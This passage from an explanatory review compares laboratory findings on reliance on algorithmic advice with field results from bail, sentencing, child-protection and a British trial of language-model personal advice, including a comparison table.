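The Swedish mammography trial has the same difficulty. It showed better detection, but it will take years to learn whether finding more cancers at screening helps women live longer.

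The gap between following advice and benefiting from it is even wider for personal advice. In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different conversations with a language model. Some spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

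An experiment that measured reliance could not have shown whether the advice affected how people felt weeks later. There is no known correct answer to whether someone should leave a job, and following the advice changes the outcome. The advice may have been poor, or sensible but too minor to have a lasting effect.

### Comparing the laboratory and the field

The table lists each field result beside the closest laboratory finding. The last column is an inference, because none of these studies was designed to test the four premises.

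| Setting | Laboratory finding | Field result | Premise most likely to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | Score improves predictions, and does better alone | More agreement, no detectable gain, more false positives from the score alone | Same errors: different information and a stricter cut-off |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Most people do worse than the score | Most judges do worse when they overrule it | None evident |
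| Bail, Kentucky | Nobody is blamed for a bad outcome | A recommendation changes decisions even without new information | Same response |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Decisions are scored against rearrest | Sentences change, with no detectable fall in reoffending | Faithful label: judges also care about youth |
| Child protection, Colorado | People can use facts the model lacks | Less harm, with no more agreement | None evident, but measures of reliance miss the benefit |
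| Personal advice, Britain | People rely heavily on language models | Most follow the advice, with no lasting gain | Known effect |

Laboratory and field studies agree most on how people respond to advice. In both, people only partly follow a score, and most of those who depart from it make worse predictions. Both also suggest that people contribute most when they have relevant information that the model lacks. Even this agreement has limits, because laboratory participants do not face elections or blame.

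In the field trials, changing people's decisions did not reliably improve outcomes. In Virginia and in the British trial, people acted on the advice, but the hoped-for benefit did not appear. In Colorado, the benefit appeared even though agreement with the advice did not increase. An experiment that ranked these three tools by how often people followed the advice would have put them in the wrong order.

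These comparisons can't explain any one difference, because the people, the tools and the cases all changed at once. A better test would have the same judges or social workers use the same tool on archived cases and on live ones. If they responded the same way to both, any remaining gap between laboratory and field would have to come from the cases, the labels or the effects of the decisions.
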